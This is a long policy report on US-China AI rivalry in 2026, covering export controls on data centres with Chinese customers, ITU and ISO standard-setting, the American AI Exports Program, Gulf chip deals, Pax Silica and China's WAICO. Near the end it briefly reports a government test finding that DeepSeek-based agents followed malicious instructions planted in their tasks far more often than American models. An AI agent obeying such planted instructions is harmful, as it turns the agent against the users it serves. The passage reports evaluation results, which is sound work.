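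The licence requirement also applies after the chips arrive. If a data centre in Norway starts with European customers and later rents too much compute to a Chinese customer, BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer that needs a licence. Data centres that were already above the threshold on 19 November have 90 days to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". An operator that ignored the deadline could lose its supply of new chips, which would hurt a growing company more than one that already has all the chips it wants.

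The rule exempts chips for "commercial recommender systems", which choose the videos or products people see online. BIS does not think these systems threaten national security in the same way. The exemption suits ByteDance and Alibaba, since TikTok and online shopping rely heavily on recommendations. It is also hard to police, because the same chips can train a language model, and a data centre operator may see only how heavily they are being used.

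A separate provision requires licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, whoever the data centre's customers are. BIS thinks the risk of chips being diverted is higher than normal in these countries. Trade data support this for Malaysia. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, a gap that could reflect smuggling. Buyers with American headquarters or parents are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports, the first of which were due on 1 December. Microsoft can therefore bring chips into Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor needs one. But the exemption would not let Microsoft rent a large cluster to ByteDance, because the rule on Chinese customers also applies to American companies.

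BIS also tightened its January 2025 checks on chip factories and packaging companies. These companies now have fewer ways to show that an advanced processor is not a restricted AI chip when the chip's designer, or the designer's parent company, is in a country that needs a licence. This makes it harder for a Chinese company to order AI chips through a design firm in Singapore, for example, but also means more paperwork for Singaporean firms that design ordinary processors.

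Finally, BIS formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule. The two approaches differ mainly in what they limit.

| | AI Diffusion Rule, 2025 | November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Where chips need a licence | Most of the world | China and other countries already under licence rules, five more countries, and data centres anywhere with large Chinese customers |
| Limit on quantity | About 50,000 H100s for most middle-group countries through 2027 | No national caps, but about 760 H100s for Chinese customers of an unlicensed data centre |
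| American cloud companies | One authorisation for most countries, with limits on how much they could build abroad | Exempt in the five countries if exporters report monthly |
| Trained models | Licences for the parameters of the most advanced closed models | No such licences |

### Reactions

China's commerce ministry warned on 17 November that it would take countermeasures if the United States acted unilaterally, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). Trump was on his way to meet Xi in Shenzhen at the time.

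Data centre companies in the five countries must now wait for licences that American competitors do not need, and some will lose Chinese customers. BIS has also threatened governments that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and a lower status in the export control system. Malaysia had tried to show that it took the problem seriously well before the rule appeared. In July 2025 it began requiring permits to export or tranship American AI chips, though these permits do not cover remote use of the chips.

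The House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 to 22 in January 2026 and sent it to the Senate. The bill would treat remote access to a controlled chip as equivalent to exporting it. It would still be useful now that BIS has acted, because the new rule controls cloud services only indirectly, through the supply and use of the chips, and BIS has not fully withdrawn its 2009 opinion. A law would give BIS clearer authority and would be harder for a later administration to drop.

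Industry's reaction depends on who is affected. Gayed welcomed the end of national caps and the advantage for American cloud companies. Morrison Foerster advised its clients to consider objecting to the threshold and to how BIS adds up linked data centres. It also called some of BIS's statements about the legality of earlier rentals "contestable". Whether those rentals were legal could matter a great deal to companies that rented out chips relying on the old opinions.

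### Can BIS enforce the rule?

A data centre operator can often find out who ultimately owns a customer. Spring's connection to ByteDance was discoverable, even though Nscale did not mention ByteDance directly in its filings for an American stock market listing and a supporting document listed Spring only as a significant customer. Morales reports that Spring provided 73% of Nscale's revenue in 2025. Most companies know something about a customer that important. An operator also cannot protect itself by not asking, because "knowledge" in American export law includes deliberately ignoring an obvious likelihood.

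A customer who wants to hide is much harder to trace. A Chinese company could rent through a chain of resellers, each with a different owner on paper. The rule covers indirect access, but the data centre would have to rely on what the first reseller told it. A company can also move its headquarters. A start-up with Chinese founders and engineers would fall outside the rule if it and its parent company were genuinely based in Singapore, even if it shared its models with companies in China.

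BIS has few people to check any of this. In 2025 a single export control officer covered Southeast Asia and Australia. Inspectors can count the chips in a building to see whether any are missing, but they need contracts, payment records and computer logs to find out who used them, and the operator holds most of these. The licensing system will produce some of this information for the five countries, but it will also produce more applications, which take up staff time that could have gone into investigations. The most regular reports will concern American-owned companies, which are probably the least likely to help Chinese customers evade the rule.

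Even imperfect enforcement could have a large effect, because frontier models need thousands of chips in one place. The companies that can provide that many are mostly large, want to keep buying from Nvidia and often depend on American investors, so they have strong reasons to turn down suspicious customers. Small providers that already have their chips have less to fear, so Chinese companies may still get compute, but it would be more scattered and more expensive.

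Some of the lost demand will go to Chinese chipmakers. *Which Chinese chipmakers will win a share of ByteDance's AI billions?* (Liu, 2026) cites analysts who thought ByteDance's spending could benefit second-tier companies such as Iluvatar CoreX. But even Huawei, the largest, makes far too few chips to replace a large volume of rentals soon. Overseas data centres also have reason to avoid Huawei, because BIS warned in May 2025 that using its Ascend processors could break American rules.

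The H200s waiting in Hong Kong are a quicker substitute. If Reuters' figure of 600,000 is right, they have nearly as much computing power as all Chinese rentals abroad, which are roughly estimated at 800,000 H100-equivalents. Beijing's policy of keeping most of them out will hurt Chinese AI companies more once those companies can no longer rent freely abroad.

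## Technical standards for AI in the ITU and ISO

A technical standard is an agreed description of how a technology should work, what its terms mean or how to test it. Unlike export controls, which determine who can get a product, standards influence how companies build it. Most companies follow them so that their products will work with other people's.

Governments and companies write international AI standards mainly in two places. One is the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency in which governments have the final say. The other is SC 42, an AI committee shared by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), in which each country's national standards body has one vote. Chinese organisations hold more posts than anyone else in the ITU's standards work but far fewer in ISO and IEC. Their best-known AI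 proposal in the ITU, a draft standard for facial recognition, failed in 2021.

### What a standard is worth

Technical standards can earn patent owners a lot of money. A patent is "standard-essential" if nobody can follow a standard without using the patented invention, so every manufacturer that follows the standard needs a licence. The American chip designer Qualcomm earned about $5.6 billion from licences in its 2024 financial year, mostly because of mobile phone standards. Patent owners have probably earned much less from AI standards, because most of these define terms, procedures or tests.

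Standards also make it easier to sell abroad. *The geopolitics of digital standards* (Teleanu, 2021) explains that under a World Trade Organization agreement, countries are supposed to base their technical rules for products on international standards, which governments generally take to mean those of the ITU, ISO and IEC. A company that helped write a standard may already have a product that meets it, while its competitors have to redesign theirs.

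Standards are voluntary until a government writes them into a law or a public contract, so the engineers who write them can influence the rules of countries they have never dealt with. Fuchs, in *Cooperation and contestation*, quotes a Chinese saying that "first tier companies make standards", second-tier companies make technology and third-tier companies make products.

### How a draft becomes a standard

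The ITU has 193 member states, and about 900 companies, universities and other organisations also take part. Study groups do the technical work, each in its own field, according to Wouters's *Corporations and the Making of Public Standards in International Law*. A government or company proposes a topic. If the study group accepts it, editors write a draft and revise it over several meetings, which typically takes about two years. Companies write many of the drafts but have no formal vote on adopting them, according to *Comments to the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights* (2023) by ITIF, a Washington think tank that receives money from technology companies.

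A finished draft takes one of two routes. On the fast route, the study group "consents" to the text and the ITU invites comments for four weeks. If nobody raises a serious objection, the draft becomes a standard. The ITU's *Requirements for IMT-2020 ultra-high definition surveillance camera* (2022) took 47 days from consent to approval. The slow route is for drafts that affect policy or regulation. The ITU consults all member governments, and any government at the final meeting can block the draft. In July 2026 one study group sent 46 drafts along the fast route and four along the slow one, according to the ITU (2026).

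ISO and IEC set up SC 42 in 2017. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), a private organisation, votes for the United States, and the Standardization Administration, a government agency, votes for China. A standard goes through four main stages:

1. Somebody proposes it. Two thirds of the committee members that vote must be in favour, and at least five must promise to send experts.
2. A working group writes a draft, and the committee's members comment on it.
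3. National bodies vote on the draft. Two thirds of the committee members that vote must support it, and no more than a quarter of all votes may be against it.
4. If the experts then make technical changes, the national bodies vote again before publication.

ISO listed 31 participating members of SC 42 in December 2020. Each member has one vote, so China has the same vote as Luxembourg however many engineers it sends. If all 31 voted, a proposal would need 21 votes to pass, so neither China nor the United States could pass or block one alone.

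### The facial recognition draft

In December 2019 the Financial Times' *Chinese tech groups shaping UN facial recognition standards*, citing leaked documents, revealed that ZTE, Dahua, China Telecom and others were proposing ITU standards for facial recognition and other kinds of surveillance. *Requirements for face recognition application in visual surveillance systems* had already been on the ITU's work programme since November 2017, but only ITU members could read the drafts.

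The proposals were meant to let surveillance equipment from different companies work together, according to Axios' *China's move on face-recognition standards* (2019). A standard for that purpose has to specify how systems store and exchange data, but this draft also specified which data to collect. It required systems to keep a database of facial features, including race, skin colour, birthmarks and scars, according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese tech companies are shaping UN facial recognition standards*. The suggested uses included checking employees' attendance, letting police examine people in public places, and comparing a country's "fugitive library" with the "local population library" to find criminals in hiding.

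Human rights lawyers objected that the companies were making policy recommendations in a technical document. A field for race was especially alarming because BIS had put Dahua and other companies on the Entity List that October over the surveillance of Uyghurs. Biometric Update's *Standards for biometric surveillance being drafted for ITU by Chinese businesses* quoted Mehwish Ansari of the campaign group Article 19 as saying that ITU standards meetings had "virtually no human rights, consumer protection, or data protection experts present". She also thought the technology was too immature for a standard. A person who worked closely with the ITU complained that a related proposal for smart street lights closely matched a product ZTE was already selling.

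The companies had expected to finish the facial recognition draft by the end of 2019 and send it through the fast route. In March 2020 the study group moved it to the slow route, which gave every government a chance to block it. Wouters writes that Western governments, including the EU and its members, organised against the Chinese proposals. At a meeting that June and July, the experts could not agree what to do with the draft (ITU, 2020). In April 2021 they agreed to stop work on it. The ITU's public record gives no reason, but the change of route probably mattered a great deal. ITU documents show that Noah Luo of Huawei chaired the study group at the time, so holding the chair was not enough to get the draft through.

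The ITU did adopt other surveillance standards. It approved *Requirements and service description for video surveillance* (2019) two days before the leak. At the 2020 meeting where experts failed to agree on a facial recognition standard, they finished three standards on cameras and video networks, and three more in April 2021, according to the ITU (2021). The ITU's *Requirements for intelligent surveillance cameras in intelligent video surveillance systems* (2022) covers automatic image analysis and grades cameras by how well they do it.

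The IEEE, an engineers' association based in the United States, eventually produced a facial recognition standard. It approved the project in December 2020, while the ITU draft was stalled, and published technical requirements for such systems in March 2023 (IEEE, 2023). The objections in the ITU were therefore probably more about the draft's contents and the choice of the ITU as its venue than about having a standard for this technology.

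Critics worried about the ITU because governments in Africa, the Middle East and Asia often adopt its standards as policy. Richard Wingfield of Global Partners Digital told the Financial Times that African states tend to go along with China and the ITU because they "don't have the resources to develop standards themselves". This is expert opinion, and nobody seems to have counted which countries adopted which standards. In 2012 the ITU approved a standard for deep packet inspection, a way of looking inside internet traffic. ITIF could not tell who uses the standard.

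Chinese technical methods may spread faster through sales than through standards committees. By 2019 Chinese companies were supplying AI surveillance technology to 63 countries, 36 of which had joined the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of infrastructure projects abroad. A city that buys Huawei's cameras and software also gets Huawei's method of storing facial data, whatever standard the ITU adopts.

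### Two ways of organising standards

China treats standards as part of industrial policy. In October 2021 the State Council and the Communist Party's Central Committee published an outline for developing national standards. They wanted at least half of the research projects in important applied technologies to produce standards by 2025, and aimed to cut the time for writing a national standard to 18 months. They also called for more cooperation with Belt and Road countries and for Chinese and foreign authorities to recognise each other's standards. By the end of 2019, according to Teleanu, China had 97 cooperation agreements with foreign and international standards bodies and had published 721 of its standards in other languages.

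In 2024, China's industry ministry and three other agencies set a goal of more than 50 new national and industry standards for AI by 2026. They also wanted Chinese organisations to help write more than 20 international standards. Companies do most of the writing, but ministries choose the priorities, and some local governments pay companies that lead an international standard. ITIF argues that no other country can coordinate its companies and pressure foreign governments to the same extent.

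In the United States, companies decide which standards they need and pay their own engineers to write them. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) coordinates the work but does not direct it. The government contributes mainly through the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that does research, publishes voluntary guidance and sends experts to committees. NIST's unit for advanced AI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), was called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025.

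The American approach works well when companies care about the result, but when they don't, nobody is required to take part. In 2019 Huawei and its Chinese partners asked the ITU to begin work on "New IP", a replacement for the basic rules by which computers exchange data on the internet. Critics feared that it would give governments and network operators more control over users. According to ITIF, American industry was late to alert the US government. The United States and European governments then defeated the proposal, arguing partly that this work belonged in the Internet Engineering Task Force, which anyone may join.

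Washington has sometimes made it harder for American companies to participate. After BIS put Huawei on the Entity List in 2019, some held back in committees that Huawei attended, because sharing technical details there might have counted as an export. BIS permitted such exchanges in June 2020 and extended the permission to other listed organisations in 2022. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 accused Chinese companies of trying to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance through international bodies.

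### Is China taking over?

People who think China is taking over international standards bodies usually point to the number of posts its organisations hold. Chinese nationals led ISO from 2015 to 2018, the ITU from 2015 to 2022 and the IEC from 2020 to 2022. Doreen Bogdan-Martin, an American, became head of the ITU in January 2023.

Posts in working committees are a better indicator of who does the work. Teleanu counted them in October and November 2021, using the organisations' own lists. A secretariat organises a committee's work, and an ITU rapporteur leads the work on one subject. 3GPP is the partnership of telecoms organisations that writes the standards for mobile networks, including 5G.

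| Posts in 2021 | China | United States | Most |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO secretariats | 68 | 98 | Germany, 132 |
| ISO secretariats in 100 committees related to digital technology | 7 | 24 | United States |
| IEC secretariats | 11 | 27 | Germany, 36 |
| ITU rapporteurs and their deputies (317 posts) | 29% | 5% | China |
| 3GPP chairs and vice-chairs | 36% | 21% | China |

China held 6 ISO secretariats in 2000 and 79 in 2019, but the number then fell. It took part in all 100 of the digital committees but ran only seven. These figures are five years old, and classifying participants by nationality can mislead. The ITU counts the American subsidiary of a Chinese company as American. SC 42 has an American secretariat, as ANSI's *ISO/IEC JTC 1, Information technology* shows, and ISO lists its chairman until the end of 2027 as Wael Diab, who worked for Huawei when the committee first met, in Beijing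 in 2018.

Counts of proposals favour China more strongly. Huawei has reportedly made about 2,000 proposals to ITU study groups. In the ITU group on smart cities and connected devices, 195 of the 313 editors were Chinese in 2021, and 43 of its 96 drafts had only Chinese editors. These figures could mean that Chinese companies dominate the subject or that few others care about it. ITIF favours the second explanation, since Western companies prefer to work elsewhere. It also finds that China often fails in the ITU because its proposals are poorly prepared and lack genuine support.

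3GPP is a better test, because all the big telecoms companies take part and have a lot of money at stake. By January 2020 Huawei had submitted more 5G proposals there, and had more approved, than any other company. But a proposal can be anything from a new method to a small correction.

Patent counts are also unreliable. Huawei had declared the most patents essential to 5G, but companies make these declarations themselves and have reason to declare too many. A 2019 study that Teleanu cites adjusted the counts for how likely the patents were to be essential. In the adjusted ranking, Ericsson came first and Huawei fifth, behind Samsung, Qualcomm and Nokia. Huawei was still a major contributor, but this ranking does not support the idea that it controls 5G.

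Case studies can show whether leading a standards group gives a country influence over its work. A Chinese expert leads the ISO working group on test scenarios for self-driving cars, and the group's first proposed standard, on terms and definitions, came from China. But Japanese and British experts reportedly led work on two other standards, and at least one Chinese proposal failed for lack of support. Teleanu found no sign that China had misused the position. However, she could not interview any Chinese participants, so her account of their aims relies on documents and outsiders.

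LeidenAsiaCentre's *China's Role in Digital Standards for Emerging Technologies* (2021) also warns against judging influence without examining how the various standards organisations work. On this evidence, China has become a leading power in telecoms standards and has a large presence in parts of the ITU, but it has not taken over standard-setting as a whole. A slower kind of influence would not appear in these counts. *Practice diffusion* argues that China is teaching other countries its way of making standards, which lays the foundations of a China-centred system.

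### Agents and safety tests in 2026

The newest contest is over standards for AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by using websites, software and other agents. An agent that books a flight needs a common format for its requests and a way to prove whom it is acting for. American companies have led so far by publishing working code. In 2024 Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol, which connects models to outside tools and data, and in 2025 Google released a protocol that lets agents exchange tasks. Chinese companies, including Alibaba, also support Anthropic's protocol.

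In early 2026, CAISI started an AI Agent Standards Initiative to help agents work securely and with one another (NIST, *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*). It plans to support industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on security and identity (ANSI, *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative*, 2026). One stated goal is "U.S. leadership in international standards bodies". CAISI began by asking companies how to secure agents and what keeps people from adopting AI, with responses due in March and April (Pillsbury, 2026).

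The ITU has made more formal progress. In July 2026 the study group that Noah Luo now chairs consented to a standard called "Framework and Requirements for AI Agent Interoperability". The three experts leading the next meeting on the subject come from China Telecom, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and a research institute under China's industry ministry. Programmers will probably keep using the American protocols because their tools already work with them. The ITU standard could matter more to governments that want an official document to cite when they buy AI systems.

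Safety testing is further from a common standard, partly because the two countries test for different things. In February 2024 China's cybersecurity standards committee set out how to carry out the security assessments under the country's 2023 rules on generative AI. A provider needs at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, from discrimination to incitement against the state, and at least 90% of the answers in a sample must be acceptable. A version of this document became a national standard in November 2025. NIST's main guidance on AI risk, from 2023, is voluntary and has no pass mark. A standard SC 42 published the same year covers how companies should manage AI risks but sets no required level of safety for models. The American and Chinese governments have discussed AI safety in talks separate from this standards work.

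American and Chinese experts still work together on the technical details. Both countries belong to SC 42. In the ITU, Justin Ridge of Nokia's American branch and Yuan Zhang of China Telecom co-chair the working party responsible for AI and video surveillance. One of the two editors of the abandoned facial recognition draft was also named Yuan Zhang. The working party plans to meet next in Brisbane in January 2027.

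## Offers of AI to other countries

The United States offers other countries complete AI systems from American companies, along with the Nvidia chips to run them. China offers open-weight models, training and membership of a new international organisation in Shanghai. The offers differ partly because China makes too few AI chips to export many and the best American models are closed.

By late 2026 both governments had promised far more than they had delivered. The Gulf states had received only a small part of the chips they expected, and the Commerce Department did not choose its first export packages until November. The Shanghai organisation had 38 signatories by then, but China had just become the first to approve the founding agreement.

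### The American export programme

The White House argued in its AI Action Plan of July 2025 that countries unable to buy American AI would turn to America's rivals. On the day it published the plan, President Trump signed Executive Order 14320, directing the Commerce Department to promote "full-stack" exports, meaning everything a customer needs to run AI. The export programme opened that October, according to Baker Botts' *U.S. Launches American AI Exports Program*.

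Companies apply in groups called consortia. The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) requires each group to cover five layers:

1. chips, servers, cloud services and other hardware
2. tools for collecting and labelling data
3. AI models
4. cybersecurity
5. applications for a particular use, such as healthcare or farming

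The company leading a package must be American, and Americans must normally own at least 51% of the company behind the model. An American company may build a package around a foreign open-weight model, but not a Chinese one. The Commerce Department expects at least 51% of the hardware's value to come from manufacturing in the United States. That could be difficult for packages built on Nvidia's Taiwanese-made chips, but the department can approve a package that falls short. It can also let a foreign company supply the main hardware or the model, but only for sales in that company's own country.

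Officials first check that an application is complete, which should take 14 working days. The Commerce Department then consults the State, War and Energy departments and the White House science office on whether the package serves the national interest, and aims to decide within 60 days. It received 78 applications by the 30 June deadline, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). On that timetable the last decisions were due in September, but the department announced the first 33 packages on 16 November. Nineteen companies, including Microsoft and IBM, lead them (Free Press Journal, *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs*, 2026).

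American diplomats will now offer these packages to foreign buyers from a "menu". *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) reports that Salesforce, a business software company, is selling its cloud system and AI agents, which run on its own models and other companies'. Approved groups also get faster export licence reviews. The faster reviews became more valuable on the day of the announcement, when BIS released its rule requiring licences for chips going to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries.

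The Commerce Department does not promise an approved group financing, a licence or a customer. A group can ask for loans, guarantees, investment or insurance against political risks, and the department passes the request to agencies such as the Export-Import Bank, which apply their own lending standards.

*It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (Winter-Levy and Tawil, 2026) warned that the programme could approve deals that companies would make anyway. The first round is open to this criticism because applicants did not have to name a buyer. However, the department prefers markets where American support could sway a customer also considering Chinese products. Since 30 November, companies have been able to apply for help with a single deal, without offering all five layers. Such deals should make it easier to judge whether the programme wins any business.

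### Chips for the Gulf

The largest American promises went to Gulf monarchies with cheap energy and money to invest. During Trump's visit in May 2025, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) agreed to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years and gained the right to buy up to 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. A fifth of the chips would go to G42, a state-backed AI company in Abu Dhabi, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. finally grants Nvidia license to ship AI GPUs to UAE*. Most of the rest would go to American companies' data centres in the UAE.

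| Country | Chips promised or sought | Progress by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| UAE | Up to 500,000 a year, including 100,000 for G42 | Licences for up to 35,000 for G42 in November 2025; a first batch of unknown size had arrived by July 2026 |
| Saudi Arabia | 600,000 over three years, according to the state-backed company Humain | Licences for up to 35,000 in November 2025; some arrived that December |
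| Qatar | Up to 300,000 through 2028 | Agreement announced on 23 November 2026 |

Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) attributes the slow deliveries to disputes within the American government. Commerce officials reportedly wanted the UAE to fulfill its investment pledges first, and others worried about G42's reported ties to Huawei.

BIS removed most of these obstacles in July 2026. Under the new rule, the UAE government and approved companies can import advanced chips without a licence (Federal Register, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, 2026). Two Emirati AI companies are on the approved list, but they must become American companies by 6 April 2027 or apply again. According to Middle East AI News' *US to ease AI chip export rules for UAE*, one of the two is G42, and American firms such as Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI can also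 bring chips into the UAE freely. The rule also makes it easier to export military equipment and satellites (Freifeld, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, 2026).

Critics writing for Just Security thought the United States had given up a great deal for very little. They found no new Emirati promises on security or relations with China, and said the earlier limits on Chinese customers were conditions of licences that no longer applied. They noted that the UAE's national security adviser had paid half a billion dollars for a share of a cryptocurrency business started by relatives of Trump and of his envoy Steve Witkoff. They suggested that this might have helped the UAE, but gave no direct evidence.

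BIS defended the change by citing the UAE's support against Iran, the UAE's export controls and the American control officer stationed there. The November rule on data centres with Chinese customers has since addressed part of the criticism about China. BIS had already said that being on the Emirati list does not override its rules on particular users and uses.

Qatar got stricter terms than the UAE four months later. Its national AI company, QAI, may receive up to 100,000 chips, and American-run data centres in the country may receive up to 200,000. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) lists conditions on physical security, remote access and customer checks, which the department's Bureau of Industry and Security will monitor.

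War may delay the Gulf projects more than paperwork did. Iranian drones and missiles hit data centres in Bahrain and the UAE in 2026. Amazon's servers in both countries went offline in early March and were still offline when Just Security's article appeared in July. Before the war, it took about 22 months to build and connect a 100-megawatt data centre in the UAE, compared with two years in the United States. According to the article's calculations, an Emirati data centre will probably earn less than an American one if the war adds six months to that time, raises construction costs by 10% and makes insurance more expensive.

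### Pax Silica

Pax Silica is an American-led group of countries that want a secure supply of the minerals, chips and machines that AI requires. The United States, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Britain, Israel and Australia founded it in December 2025, according to the Hudson Institute (2026). Qatar and the UAE joined in January, and India in February (Bloomberg Law's *India Formally Joins US-Led Pact on Supply Chain Security* (2026)). Ten more countries signed in June (Digital Policy Alert), and the European Commission signed for the EU at the same time (European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026)).

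The group's 24 members include the home countries of ASML and the largest memory makers, as well as mining countries such as Australia and Chile. Taiwan, the home of TSMC, is not on the membership list in *Five Asean countries join China-led AI group* (Starr, 2026).

Pax Silica's members have signed declarations faster than they have built anything. In June nearly three dozen countries also endorsed a text that favours economic growth over strict AI regulation, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge, described one practical project to The National (2026), a platform called Pax Pass for members that ship valuable AI goods through Panama. In August the State Department launched a programme to speed up trade in such goods (PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (2026)),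 though faster shipping does not replace Chinese refining.

### China's organisation in Shanghai

On 26 July 2025, three days after Trump's export order, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) at a conference in Shanghai. He warned delegates, many of them from developing countries, that AI could become a "monopoly", according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China*. The Chinese government also released a 13-point Global AI Governance Action Plan, which called for more data centres and networks in developing countries, open-source models, training and a central role for the United Nations.

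In Shanghai on 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the agreement establishing the World AI Cooperation Organization, with UN Secretary-General António Guterres present (Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026)). They included Russia, Brazil, and 10 African and 12 Asian countries, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). Iran, Vietnam, Tanzania and four others signed on 31 July, Fudan University (2026) reports. By November the organization had 38 founding members, and China's legislature had become the first to approve the agreement (EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026)).

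Few WAICO members have much AI of their own. Among the first 29 members, only China, Brazil, Russia and Malaysia ranked in the top 30 of an index of national AI capacity that Starr cites. China may want such members, since countries with little AI have the most to gain from help. Russia's deputy prime minister hopes to use WAICO to promote Russian models.

China has promised 5,000 training places over five years, centres for applying AI in several regions, and wider access to Mazu, an AI system that warns of dangerous weather. If the other 37 signatories shared the training places equally, each would get about 27 a year. That could help a small ministry but would not create an AI industry. Some training has begun. *Sino-ASEAN ties seen as key to forging inclusive AI* (Cheng, 2026) reports that more than 100 officials and academics from China and Southeast Asia met in Kuala Lumpur in January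 2026 for a course and seminar.

### Who uses Chinese models?

China's most useful offer is open-weight models, which other countries can use without a treaty. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot already publish them for commercial reasons. In July 2026 the government promised to provide "open-source, high-performance large models to the world", according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI integration, wider use will empower industries* (2026). Officials are taking credit for something companies were doing anyway, but the models are still available to, for example, a ministry in Kenya.

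Nobody can count all the users of an open-weight model, because people can run it on their own machines without telling anyone. Chinese models led in Hugging Face downloads in 2025, 41% to 31%, but those figures include repeat downloads and do not show which countries the users are in.

Researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, counted visits to chatbot websites in 135 countries. The share of visits going to Chinese chatbots rose from 3% to 13% in the two months after DeepSeek released R1, but American companies remained far ahead. Microsoft used anonymised data from its own products to estimate DeepSeek's share of use in each country in the second half of 2025.

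| Country | DeepSeek's estimated share |
|---|---|
| China | 89% |
| Belarus | 56% |
| Cuba | 49% |
| Russia | 43% |
| Ethiopia, Niger, Uganda and Zimbabwe | 11–14% |

The high shares outside China are in countries where OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services, so DeepSeek had little American competition there. The African figures are better evidence that a free model attracts users. But Microsoft has less data from phones, which most Africans use to go online, and neither study can detect a company running a Chinese model on its own servers.

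Anthropic publishes the most detailed figures by country on the use of American models. In September 2025 it compared each country's share of Claude use with its share of the world's working-age population. Israel's share of use was about seven times its share of population, and Singapore's was more than four times, while India's and Nigeria's were less than a third. These figures cover only one company, but they fit the view that closed American models sell best in rich countries.

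### From two resolutions to a global framework

In 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted one resolution on AI proposed by the United States and another proposed by China. Neither is binding, and both leave out military AI. Each country co-sponsored the other's text.

| | American resolution, 21 March 2024 | Chinese resolution, 1 July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Main subject | Safe, secure and trustworthy AI for development | Helping developing countries build AI capacity |
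| Distinctive request | Stop using AI systems that cannot comply with human rights law | Provide a fair, open and non-discriminatory business environment |
| Co-sponsors | More than 120 | More than 140 |

The wording on business suited China, which objects to American chip controls, but it was vague enough for the United States to accept. After Trump returned to office, the United States turned against UN work on AI while China kept supporting it. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and an annual dialogue on AI governance. In February 2026, 117 countries voted for the panel's members, and only the United States and Paraguay voted against.

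Trump told the General Assembly in September 2026 that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026). At the Security Council that week, the foreign minister of Pakistan, a founding member of WAICO, warned that safety measures must not become "instruments of denial of technology". Many developing countries share Pakistan's worry that rules for the most powerful models will also deny them access to those models.

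On 23 November, Guterres called on governments to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). The General Assembly could adopt a framework without American support, as it did when it appointed the panel, but it could not force American companies to accept inspections.

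### Malaysia deals with both

Malaysia is a founding member of WAICO and hosts data centres for both American and Chinese companies. Alibaba opened its third there in July 2025. Malaysia also has an AI memorandum with China, and the Malaysian company MYEG has set up a joint laboratory with a Chinese state-owned firm. DeepSeek, Huawei and Alibaba are due to take part, according to Seetao, and the laboratory is meant to adapt AI products for Southeast Asia.

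American terms restrict Malaysia more than Chinese terms do. In May 2025 a deputy minister announced that Malaysia would install 3,000 units of Huawei's Ascend AI hardware and use a DeepSeek model. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had warned the week before that using Ascend chips could break American rules, and the minister's office withdrew the statement a day after she made it. Malaysia requires permits to export American AI chips, but its companies still fell under the American licence requirements of November 2026. American-owned data centres in the country can avoid those requirements.

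Malaysia accepts these terms because it earns a lot from the American supply chain. It ranks fourth in the world in net exports of AI hardware, according to IMF figures that Starr cites. Malaysia has not lost that business by joining WAICO. Other governments see no need to choose between WAICO and Pax Silica. Kazakhstan belongs to both, and Indonesia's economy minister, Airlangga Hartarto, called them "not necessarily at odds".

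### Which supplier is safer to depend on?

The main complaint about the American offer is that its conditions keep changing. In less than two years, the rules for Malaysia went from a planned national cap on chips to no cap and then to licences. A data centre takes about two years to build, so the rules can easily change before a planned one opens. Closed models carry a similar risk. Users of Anthropic's Fable 5 lost access to it because of an export control measure.

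American officials can say that most of these changes were aimed at Chinese customers and that countries with good controls get better treatment, as the UAE did, but Malaysia's experience makes this less reassuring.

Data access is a concern with both American and Chinese suppliers. The CLOUD Act, a 2018 law, lets American authorities obtain data that American cloud companies store abroad, though they generally need a court order or warrant, which the companies can challenge. China's 2017 intelligence law obliges organisations to support state intelligence work, and DeepSeek's app stores users' data in China. A government can avoid sending its data there by running DeepSeek's model on its own servers.

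Running the model locally does not remove its weaknesses. In September 2025 CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, reported that agents built on a version of R1 were 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their tasks. It also found that DeepSeek's models repeated more of the Chinese government's claims. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which promotes the American packages, but outsiders can check its results because DeepSeek's weights are public. They can also retrain the model to correct some of its faults.

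Critics of China's offer also cite surveillance, since Chinese companies had supplied AI surveillance technology to 63 countries by 2019. By the same count, American companies had supplied it to 32, so buying American technology does not remove the concern. Local law and the buyer's intentions probably matter more than where the technology comes from.

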